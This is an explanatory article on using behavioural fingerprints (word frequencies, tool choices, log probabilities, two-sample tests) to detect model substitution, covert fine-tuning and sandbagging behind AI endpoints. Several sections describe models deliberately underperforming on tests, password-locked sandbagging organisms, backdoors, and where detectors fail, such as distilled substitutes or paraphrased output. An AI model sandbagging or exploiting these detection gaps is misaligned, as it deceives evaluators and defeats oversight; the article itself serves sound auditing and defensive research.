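# Using a language model's behavioural fingerprint to detect sandbagging and tampering

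## What a behavioural fingerprint is and what it might reveal

A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical profile of what a language model usually outputs. An auditor builds one by sending the model many prompts and summarising the replies, including which word tends to come first, how long the answers are, and which questions the model gets wrong. Some weeks later, the auditor sends the same prompts again. If the new replies differ from the profile by more than chance can explain, either the model or the way its provider runs it has changed.

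Most users reach a model through an endpoint, an address at which a provider serves it, and see only the text it returns. They trust that the endpoint still serves the same model as last month. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that regulators do the same when they assess a model once and assume that the provider continues to serve it. An auditor might suspect one of three problems. The provider may have put a different model behind the same name. Someone may have retrained the model without saying so. Or the model may have underperformed on a test so that the people responsible for it would think it less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it is.

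### How a language model arrives at its words

A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. What it produces depends on its weights, the (often billions of) numbers that training has set. From the weights and the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

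P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The most likely token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at a temperature of 2. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

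The log probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability at a temperature of 1. In the example, the three values are roughly −0.4, −1.4 and −2.4. An auditor who can see these values learns much more than one who sees only the text, because each token in the text is just one sample from the underlying probabilities. Only some providers return log probabilities, and they do so only for the few most probable tokens.

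Several things can shift these odds. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights. LoRA, a cheaper variant, trains a small set of added numbers instead of the weights themselves. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves money and somewhat alters the outputs. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the provider or developer places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. It can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The hardware and the software that runs on it can also shift the odds.

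A fingerprint has to be a property of many outputs because a single reply shows very little. The token with a 9% chance in the example will turn up about once in eleven draws, and a quite different model might also produce it. Even log probabilities vary between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probability of any given token kept moving around its average, with no sign that the model had changed. They attribute this variation to other users' requests, which the provider processes in the same batch, and to successive requests running on different chips. The average is much steadier than the individual readings. An auditor therefore collects a reference sample, a set of outputs known to come from the genuine model, and compares new outputs with it in bulk.

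### What each suspicion needs for comparison

Model substitution means answering some or all requests with a model other than the one named. The motive may be mundane. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers might quietly deploy quantised versions to save money or switch to a lighter model at peak hours. Covert, or undisclosed, fine-tuning has a wider range of motives, from hurriedly patching a model against misuse to an attacker planting a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

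For both of these, the auditor compares the model with an earlier or certified version. If the weights are public, the auditor can run a copy and sample from it. If they are secret, the reference sample has to come from the endpoint at an earlier date, and the comparison is reliable only if the endpoint was serving the right model then. If the provider had already swapped the model, the fingerprint will match for as long as the wrong model stays in place.

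This difficulty is normal with sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its real ability on a test. The model may have underperformed since its first test, in which case there is no fingerprint from before the sandbagging to compare against. Its fingerprint could be completely stable even though it has been sandbagging all along.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how important the missing baseline is. In this experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, one team prepared five models. Some were "model organisms", which researchers train on purpose to show an unwanted behaviour. These underperformed unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password gave the organisers a baseline. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if it scored at least ten percentage points higher with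 the password than without it on at least one task. The auditing team had the models, their test results and a weaker model that they knew to be benign, but not the password.

In the first phase, when the auditors did no further training on the models, they classified one of the five correctly. They missed a sandbagger and flagged all three benign models, partly because the other team had taught those models harmless oddities such as switching languages or using double negatives. Five models are far too few to give an error rate, and the other team was trying to mislead the auditors. But the false positives still matter for fingerprinting, because a model can behave strangely in ways unrelated to its ability.

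An auditor who has no password, and therefore no reference sample, can use two other methods. The first is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability. The auditor changes the prompt or trains the model a little more, then checks whether its score jumps. The second is to check whether the pattern of wrong answers fits a model that is trying its best. For instance, a weak model should mostly fail the hard questions, while one that is failing on purpose may spread its errors differently. Both methods rely on an assumption about how an honest model would behave, which a reference sample would have shown directly.

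### What a statistical test can establish

Suppose the reference sample shows that a model starts its reply to a certain prompt with "Sure" half the time, and the auditor fears it has been replaced by a particular model that does so 80% of the time. The auditor collects ten new replies and counts how many start with "Sure". The test tries to reject the null hypothesis, which is that nothing has changed and the true rate is still 50%.

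The auditor must decide how many replies beginning with "Sure" should raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of honest, unchanged cases that the test flags, and power is the share of changed cases that it flags. The auditor can calculate both for each possible threshold using the binomial distribution, which gives the probabilities for repeated independent draws. The same definitions apply to sandbagging tests, where the cases to catch are sandbagging models. Some papers call power "recall".

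| Replies opening with "Sure" needed for an alarm | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 38% | 97% |
| 7 of 10 | 17% | 88% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 68% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 38% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 11% |

A stricter threshold falsely flags fewer honest providers but misses more dishonest ones. Plotting power against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Papers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a changed case scores higher than an unchanged one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and the ten-reply test gives about 0.92.

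More data improves both rates. With forty replies and an alarm threshold of 27, the false positive rate drops to about 2% and the power rises to about 98%.

A false positive rate of 2% means that the test raises an alarm in 2% of the cases where the model is unchanged. The share of alarms that are false can differ from 2%, because it also depends on how rare tampering is. The model may also have changed even if the test raises no alarm. With ten replies and a threshold of nine, the test would miss this substitute more often than detect it.

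The example is also easier than most real cases because the auditor knows what the substitute would do. Usually nobody knows this, so the test has to look for any change in behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat two endpoints as equal only if they give the same distribution of responses to every prompt, and they don't try to distinguish between causes of change. They reason that any systematic difference can break an application or compromise research, whatever its cause. This approach is sensible for monitoring, but most of the work needed to support an accusation would remain, because detecting a difference doesn't show what caused it.

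*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) defines its null hypothesis as θ₀ = θ₁, where θ stands for the model's parameters, essentially its weights, at two different times. But the changes it aims to detect include new system prompts, compiler optimisations and requests sent to the wrong server, which need not affect the weights. An alarm from such a test shows that the outputs differ. More evidence is needed to show that someone altered the weights, and more still to show that someone meant to deceive.

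Low scores on a test raise the same problem. Taylor and colleagues list several possible causes of hidden underperformance. A model might hold back for strategic reasons, or a bad actor might train it to fool evaluators. The underperformance could also be accidental, left over from a botched attempt to remove dangerous knowledge or from training that suppressed open refusals but not quiet ones.

A model's underperformance can be its provider's own policy. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and the system card, the document of safety disclosures that accompanies a release, stated that the model would give weakened help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage, which lists prompt modification, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. *Anthropic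 walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company apologised after a backlash from researchers and said it would make the restriction visible. An auditor who had come across the weakened answers might well have suspected sandbagging.

But a fingerprint covers only the kinds of prompt used to build it, and an auditor would have needed some luck to include prompts that triggered the restriction. Anthropic put the share of affected traffic at about 0.03%, so a thousand prompts resembling ordinary use would have triggered it 0.3 times on average.

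### Silent changes on record

The best-known cases of behaviour changing without notice in 2025 concern Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it. Users could find the instruction because xAI let them see the system prompt.

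On May 14 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball salaries or the renaming of HBO's streaming service. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The edit bypassed the company's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

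Publishing Grok's prompts turned out to be a weak safeguard. In July a code update brought back a set of discarded instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic replies. The update stayed live for 16 hours. According to xAI's statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), its engineers removed lines one after another to find the ones responsible. The company also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as NDTV reported, so the weights had not changed. The software developer Simon Willison then noticed that one of the offending lines was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. Anyone relying on that history would have missed the instruction, but its effect was visible in Grok's replies by the next morning.

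Anthropic's faults that same summer were harder to notice than Grok's changes and lasted longer. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), describes two separate bugs. One degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and the other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. A fuller postmortem later in September identified three faults. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31, while misconfigured servers corrupted some outputs and a compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

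The symptoms differed across hardware platforms, and the complaints pointed to no single cause. Anthropic's internal checks missed the problem at first, as The Decoder reported, and it took many user reports to track it down. The company insists that it never lowers quality on purpose. The engineering detail it published makes that believable in this case, but nobody could have confirmed it from the outputs.

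A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. None of the three changes affected the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, so an auditor sampling the model through the API would have found nothing wrong while users of the tool were getting worse answers.

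These incidents are public because they were bad enough for people to complain. To look for others, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks in a combined 4.1 years of tracking, or about two per endpoint per year. At another provider, Chutes, they found 11 likely changes in a combined 13 years, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Some of these changes may have been just a new graphics card or a software upgrade.

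## Choosing which habits to record

To build a fingerprint, an auditor first has to decide which features of the model's writing to count. A good feature stays roughly constant across topics and differs between models. Scholars of stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, have long searched human prose for such features. Their findings about the effects of topic and genre apply closely to language models.

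### Why small words identify authors

Historians long disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve of the Federalist papers, essays published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to urge New York to ratify the US Constitution. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to identify the author of each one by counting words.

Sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, because their averages were 34.55 and 34.59 words. Subject vocabulary was little better, because either man would use "war" more in an essay about the armed forces than in one about voting. Mosteller and Wallace call words that depend this heavily on the topic "contextual" and consider them dangerous. They had more success with function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that writers need whatever the topic.

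The best of these was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton should therefore contain about six. If each occurrence were independent, about one in 400 of Hamilton's essays of that length would contain no "upon", compared with 72% of Madison's.

Evidence from one word is still fragile. A later edition had dropped an "upon" from paper 58, and putting it back cuts the odds in Madison's favour by a factor of about 16. Mosteller and Wallace therefore combined 30 words. Eight very common ones ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together contributed more than "upon" did. The result favoured Madison for all twelve papers. The odds were lowest for paper 55, at 80 to 1 after they reduced them to allow for known flaws in the method.

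In a simpler version of the analysis, they chose and weighted their words using half of the essays whose author was certain, then tested them on the other half. The two authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart in the first half but only 4.5 in the second, because some words had separated the authors only by luck. The words they had judged most contextual did worst, falling from 1.3 to 0.3, while "upon" did about as well as before. An auditor who picks the features that best separate two models and then measures success on the same outputs will be overconfident for the same reason.

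The result also depends on the assumed pattern of variation. Authors use some words in clusters, and a calculation that ignores this treats repeated uses as more independent than they are. For one essay known to be Hamilton's, ignoring clustering raised the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

### Measuring the distance between two styles

Many stylometrists now use a simpler measure called Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, write it as

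Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|, where zᵢ(A) = (pᵢ(A) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here n is the number of words the analyst chose to count, and pᵢ(A) is the rate of word i in text A. That rate has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ across a collection of texts. Subtracting one z-score from the other cancels the mean, so each word contributes |pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B)| / σᵢ.

Suppose an auditor has reference samples from models A and B and wants to know which model produced some new outputs. The rates below are invented and are all per 1,000 words.

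| Word | Standard deviation | Model A | Model B | New outputs | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8 | 60 | 48 | 56 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| and | 4 | 30 | 26 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| which | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Delta (average) | | | | | 0.92 | 0.58 |

The new outputs are closer to model B. If the auditor had added up the raw differences, model A would have looked closer, at 8.5 against 9.5, because "the" is so common that its ordinary variation outweighs the differences in the other words. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to words whose rates are normally steady. The last two columns also show that most of the distance from model A comes from "which", so the auditor can go back to the outputs and see how the model uses it.

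Delta ranks the candidates even if none of them wrote the text, so the analyst needs a separate cutoff for rejecting them all. It also treats the words as independent of one another and assumes that their rates have a similarly shaped distribution for every author. Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* (2006), draw out these assumptions and conclude that the method should only be used to compare documents of the same well-defined type. Literary scholars often struggle to meet that condition because they can't request new texts from dead authors, but an auditor can meet it by sending both endpoints the same prompts.

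### Naming the model behind a text

Language models have strong habits of this sort. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 replies from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

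To see which features gave the models away, they altered the replies in various ways and repeated the exercise.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases written by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
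| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

The classifier still did well when the words were shuffled. Shuffling leaves little except word frequencies, which are the evidence Delta uses. Function words differed here too, with Claude using "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. Some phrases were also especially common in one model's text, such as "certainly" for ChatGPT and "according to" for Claude.

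The classifier got its high score on paraphrases after Sun and colleagues trained it on other paraphrased replies. An auditor who doesn't know that someone is paraphrasing a model's output would have trained it on the original replies, and may get a lower score.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) compared how well different features of a reply identify the model that wrote it. They used one model from each of eight families, so guessing would score 12.5%. On the raw replies, length and layout gave 52% accuracy, and sequences of words and characters gave 80%. They then had a language model paraphrase every reply and removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 23% for length and layout and to 54% for word and character sequences. If an auditor can record only one aspect of ordinary prose, wording seems a better choice than formatting.

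Closely related models are much harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. They could also distinguish two different base models with 96.5% accuracy, but after they trained both on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy dropped to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Much of what looks like a model's own style may therefore come from the text used in its later training.

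Current models have the same problem. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single story, news article or op-ed and asked which AI company's model had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It was right at most 35% of the time for eight other developers, and it usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, may be responsible. If so, a provider who replaces an expensive model with a cheap one distilled from it would be among the hardest to catch by style.

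A classifier's answer can also mislead when the true source isn't among its options. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then gave the classifier Grok's replies, it labelled 82.8% of them ChatGPT. An auditor who saw that result for an unknown endpoint might accuse the provider of serving the wrong model. It would be safer to test only whether the new outputs match the reference sample, without trying to identify the model that produced them.

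### Comparing whole distributions

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, took this approach with very simple features. They had five OpenAI text-completion models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and collected 22,000 texts from each model. For every text they computed the word count, the share of long words, a sentiment score, measures of vocabulary range and several other features.

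The features were compared using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of just their averages. If 40% of the reference texts are under 100 words long and 55% of the new ones are, the gap between the two distributions at that length is 0.15. The test statistic is the largest such gap at any length. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that big if nothing had changed, and a p-value below 5% usually counts as a detection.

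Testing many features creates a new problem. With eleven independent features, each tested at 5%, an unchanged model would fail at least one test 43% of the time. Dima and colleagues tried two remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests and raises an alarm if any p-value is below the result. Fisher's method combines the p-values of k independent tests into a single number,

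Ψ = −2 Σᵢ ln pᵢ

which follows a known distribution (chi-squared with 2k degrees of freedom) if nothing has changed.

Fisher's method is better at detecting weak evidence of change across several features, while Bonferroni is better at detecting strong evidence in one. Suppose three features give p-values of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10. None is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017, but Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.011, which is below 0.05 and raises an alarm. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, Bonferroni raises an alarm, while Fisher's method gives 0.09 and doesn't. An auditor should pick a method before looking at the results, because choosing whichever one raises an alarm would increase the rate of false alarms again.

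Fisher's method also assumes that the features are independent. Dima and colleagues used it on word count, sentiment and vocabulary range, which they call "arguably independent". But all three come from the same texts, and measures of vocabulary range tend to depend on text length. Bonferroni is safer here because it remains valid when the features are related.

To see how small a change they could detect, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from two models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They compared pairs of collections in which the successor's share differed by a set amount. No method detected a difference of 1%. With 22,000 texts per collection, word count alone detected every 3% difference and 84% of the 2% differences. The combined methods, Fisher's and Bonferroni, also detected every 3% difference but no 2% differences. With 11,000 texts, word count detected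 97% of the 3% differences, and the combined methods needed a difference of 4%.

If two collections differ by 1% in their mix of models, the expected gap between their distributions is at most 0.01, even if the two models never write texts of the same length. With 22,000 texts in each collection, the gap has to exceed about 0.013 to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting differences smaller than 1% would therefore take more data, however good the feature.

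These results are probably better than an auditor would get in practice. The successor's texts were more than two and a half times as long on average, so the difference was unusually easy to detect by word count. The many scores of exactly zero are also odd, because even two samples from the same source should fail a 5% test about one time in twenty. These zeros suggest that the collections in each pair shared most of their texts, which removes much of the random variation between separate samples.

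### What an auditor can record

Besides wording and formatting, an auditor can ask fixed questions that call for very short answers and record how often each answer comes up. This needs few tokens, and even short text can be informative. In the five-model experiment by Sun and colleagues, the first token of a reply was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. However, this method can miss changes that don't affect the answers to the chosen questions.

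A newer option is to record which tools a model chooses. Many language models now work as agents that can call outside tools, such as a calendar or an email program, and some services return only the tool call and discard any text around it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, use the stable preferences that models have between tools that do the same job. They might offer a model three calendar tools, ask it to schedule a meeting and record which one it picks. They shuffle the tools each time and keep the descriptions similar in length, so that neither order nor length affects the choice.

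AgentProv's fingerprint is how often a model picks each tool across 20 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. To compare two endpoints, AgentProv adds up the squared differences between their rates, then shuffles the endpoint labels 1,000 times to see how large a total chance would produce. It told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself. The 1,000 requests needed for a fingerprint cost less than a dollar at typical prices.

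Wang and colleagues also found that some kinds of training change these preferences more than others. A version of Qwen3 trained for step-by-step reasoning was about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models as they were from each other. The Hermes models, which apply the same chat training recipe to different base models, each stayed closer to its own base model than to the other Hermes models. Tool choices may therefore be a weak sign of fine-tuning that mainly changes a model's manner.

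Log probabilities are the most sensitive signal to record when a provider offers them. Chauvin and colleagues used them to detect a single step of fine-tuning, requesting only one output token at a time.

| Channel | Access needed | Amount of output | Changes it should register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Any endpoint that returns text | About 250 tokens to guess the family behind one reply; 11,000 or more texts to notice a 3% mixture | Model substitution, a new system prompt, fine-tuning that affects style |
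| Formatting | Text with its formatting marks intact | Counts of headings, lists and bold text over many replies | Substitution by another family, new instructions about layout |
| Short answers to fixed questions | Any endpoint that returns text | A few tokens per request, with many repeats of each question | Any change that affects those particular answers |
| Tool choices | An endpoint that accepts tool definitions | About 1,000 tool calls, with no prose needed | Substitution, training that affects tool use |
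| Log probabilities | A provider that returns them | One token per request, with repeats | Very small changes to the weights, but also changes in how the provider runs the model |

All five need a reference sample. None of them measures ability, so an auditor who suspects sandbagging also has to record which questions the model gets right.

### Telling the model from its circumstances

The main objection to using style as a fingerprint is that it varies with topic, genre and instructions, so an unchanged model can look like a different one.

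Dima and colleagues, for example, had Llama 3 70B write three sets of 3,000 book reviews. For one set they added a line to the system prompt saying that the model was "the brightest and happiest LLM ever", and for another that it was the darkest and saddest. In both cases they told it to ignore the line. The average sentiment score was 0.58 without the addition, 0.48 with the happy line and 0.42 with the sad one. Every pair of sets differed significantly on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, although the weights were the same throughout. They count this as a success because they wanted to detect tampering with the prompt, but it would have been a false positive for an auditor checking whether the provider had swapped the model.

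Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They kept the weights of five small models fixed and changed only the system prompt, to a single space, a stock sentence or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. A kernel test, which compares samples of text by their similarity, wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 comparisons. A test based on how highly the reference model ranks each token was wrong in 8. AgentProv was wrong in only one, where the longest prompt changed the format of the model's tool calls. Tool choices seem steadier than wording, but with 15 comparisons, AgentProv's actual false positive rate could easily be 20% or more.

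Hidden prompts are common enough to matter. Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt template.

Stylometrists deal with the problem partly by choosing features that change little with context. Mosteller and Wallace warn that even some function words are unsafe, and single out pronouns and auxiliary verbs as dangerously contextual. The warning seems to apply to language models too, since telling one to act as a friendly assistant could easily make it use "I" and "you" more often. Mosteller and Wallace also recommend collecting writing by a known author on varied subjects, to see how much the rate of each word varies within that author's work. An auditor can do the same by building the reference sample from many kinds of prompt and discarding features that vary widely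 between them.

Another approach is to compare each text with others of the same type or on the same topic. When Desai and colleagues apply Burrows's Delta, they standardise the word rates separately within each type of text, so that a news story isn't marked as unusual for differing from fiction. Modarres and colleagues put all the replies to a given prompt in either the training data or the test data, so that their classifier can't score well by recognising the topic. To remove the topic's influence more directly, they also converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' replies to the same prompt. Accuracy rose from 66% to 84%, which suggests that differences between prompts had been obscuring differences between models. The subtraction only works if the auditor has replies from every candidate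 model.

It also helps to test a fingerprint on prompts unlike those used to build it. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of prompts and tested them on three others, including real conversations with users. The classifiers identified which of four open-weight models had written a response with at least 88% accuracy. Telling the models to answer in plain text, without lists or bold type, only reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%. So a different topic or a simple formatting instruction doesn't erase a model's style. But a classifier can pick the closest of four models even when the style has shifted somewhat, whereas a test for any difference may raise an alarm over the same shift.

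These methods work best when the auditor knows the conditions, but the system prompt on someone else's endpoint is usually hidden. An auditor can sometimes detect one indirectly from the number of tokens the provider reports processing, since a count higher than the auditor's own suggests added text. Wang and colleagues found extra tokens on five of nine third-party endpoints. The kernel test raised an alarm on all five, while AgentProv did so only on the one with the most added text, about 25 tokens. These results are consistent with hidden prompts causing the kernel test's extra alarms, but they can't confirm it, because nobody outside the providers knows which models those endpoints were serving.

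Auditors may sometimes want a fingerprint that is sensitive to the system prompt. Grok's odd behaviour in 2025 came from changes to its prompt, and a fingerprint of tool choices might well have missed it. An auditor can record both wording and tool choices with little extra work. If the wording shifts and the tool choices don't, a new prompt is a more likely explanation than a new model, though fine-tuning that affects only style could produce the same pattern.

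## Testing whether a different model is answering

Asking a model what it is is the easiest way to check which model is behind an endpoint, but the answers are unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models questions such as "Who are you?" 500 times each. The models could name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or numerical precision were right. A provider serving a cheaper version of the advertised model would therefore pass this test. A provider serving another company's model might also pass, because a system prompt telling the model that it was Llama usually made it claim to be Llama.

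Exam scores don't help much in detecting quantisation. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Cai and colleagues also trained style classifiers, like those of Sun and colleagues, to tell each of four models from its 8-bit version. Their accuracy was between 49% and 52%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

A two-sample test, which checks only whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source, is more sensitive.

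### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind. The auditor first chooses a set of prompts. The main experiments used 25, each asking the model to continue a paragraph from a 100-character fragment of a Wikipedia article, with five languages represented. The auditor then collects about ten continuations of each prompt from the genuine model and ten from the endpoint, using the same temperature and length limit for both, which gives two samples of about 250 texts each.

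The next step is to measure how far apart the samples are. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two texts are. If y and y′ are independent answers from the genuine model, and w and w′ are independent answers from the endpoint, then for each prompt

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(y, w)]

where E stands for the average over many draws. The first two terms are the similarity within each source, and the third is twice the similarity between them. If both sources are the same model, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The auditor averages the result over all the prompts.

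Suppose the possible answers to a prompt are "heads" and "tails". The genuine model answers "heads" 70% of the time and a substitute does so 50% of the time. The simplest kernel gives 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the substitute match with probability 0.50, and one answer from each model also match with probability 0.50. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

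The auditor doesn't know these probabilities, so they have to estimate the discrepancy from the samples. They can then use a permutation test to check whether the estimate is larger than chance would produce. The test pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the discrepancy. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a discrepancy at least as large as the original estimate.

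If the genuine model outputs "heads" in 7 of 10 samples and the endpoint does so in 5 of 10, about 65% of random shuffles of the source labels produce a difference at least this large, so there is no evidence of a swap. If the counts are 70 and 50 out of 100, only about 0.6% of shuffles do.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers the auditor needs from each side for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate:

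| How often the substitute says "heads" | Discrepancy | Answers needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.32 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 93 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 356 |
| 65% | 0.005 | about 1,380 |

Halving the gap between the two models roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell them apart. Detecting a model very similar to the genuine one by repeating a single question therefore takes many answers.

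*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit relays, which are services that pass a customer's requests on to other companies' models. The auditor repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Language models asked to pick a number at random tend to favour particular numbers, and the favourites vary from model to model. An audit uses five questions and 250 requests.

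Each question gives a p-value, and Miao and colleagues combine the five with the Cauchy combination test. The test converts each p-value p into tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results and converts the average back into a p-value. A very small p-value becomes a very large number, so one informative question can outweigh several uninformative ones. For the p-values 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, which Fisher's method combined into 0.09, the Cauchy test gives about 0.03.

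Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another and reported high detection rates. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, not counting the stored reference sample. A changed system prompt can also trigger the test.

### From single words to paragraphs

Exact matching works for coin tosses, but two 50-token continuations are almost never identical, even if the same model wrote both, so nearly every comparison scores zero. Gao and colleagues replace exact matching with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. For example, "The bank opened in London in 1972" and "The bank began in London in 1972" match at six positions out of seven. In one comparison on the Wikipedia prompts, the Hamming kernel detected a 4-bit version of the model 93% of the time, compared with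 5% for exact matching.

The Hamming kernel ignores how words combine. If a model answers "yes sir" half the time and "no madam" the other half, and a substitute answers "yes madam" or "no sir" equally often, each word is as common at each position in both. The discrepancy is therefore zero however many answers the auditor collects, although exact matching would catch the substitute easily. Real models are unlikely to differ this neatly, but a discrepancy near zero still doesn't prove that two models are the same.

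Position also matters a great deal, since one extra character at the start of a text moves everything after it.

### What Model Equality Testing detected

In the 2024 experiments the test had a median power of 77.4% at an average of ten samples per prompt. The changes it had to detect were three levels of reduced precision and a watermark, a statistical pattern that some providers add so that they can recognise their own output later. The median hides large differences between models:

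| Genuine model | Power against a 4-bit version | Power against an 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The test had a false positive rate of about 5% and was almost useless against an 8-bit version of Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor can't assume that statistical power measured on one model will carry over to another, even in the same family. It would be better to quantise a copy of the model in question and measure the power directly.

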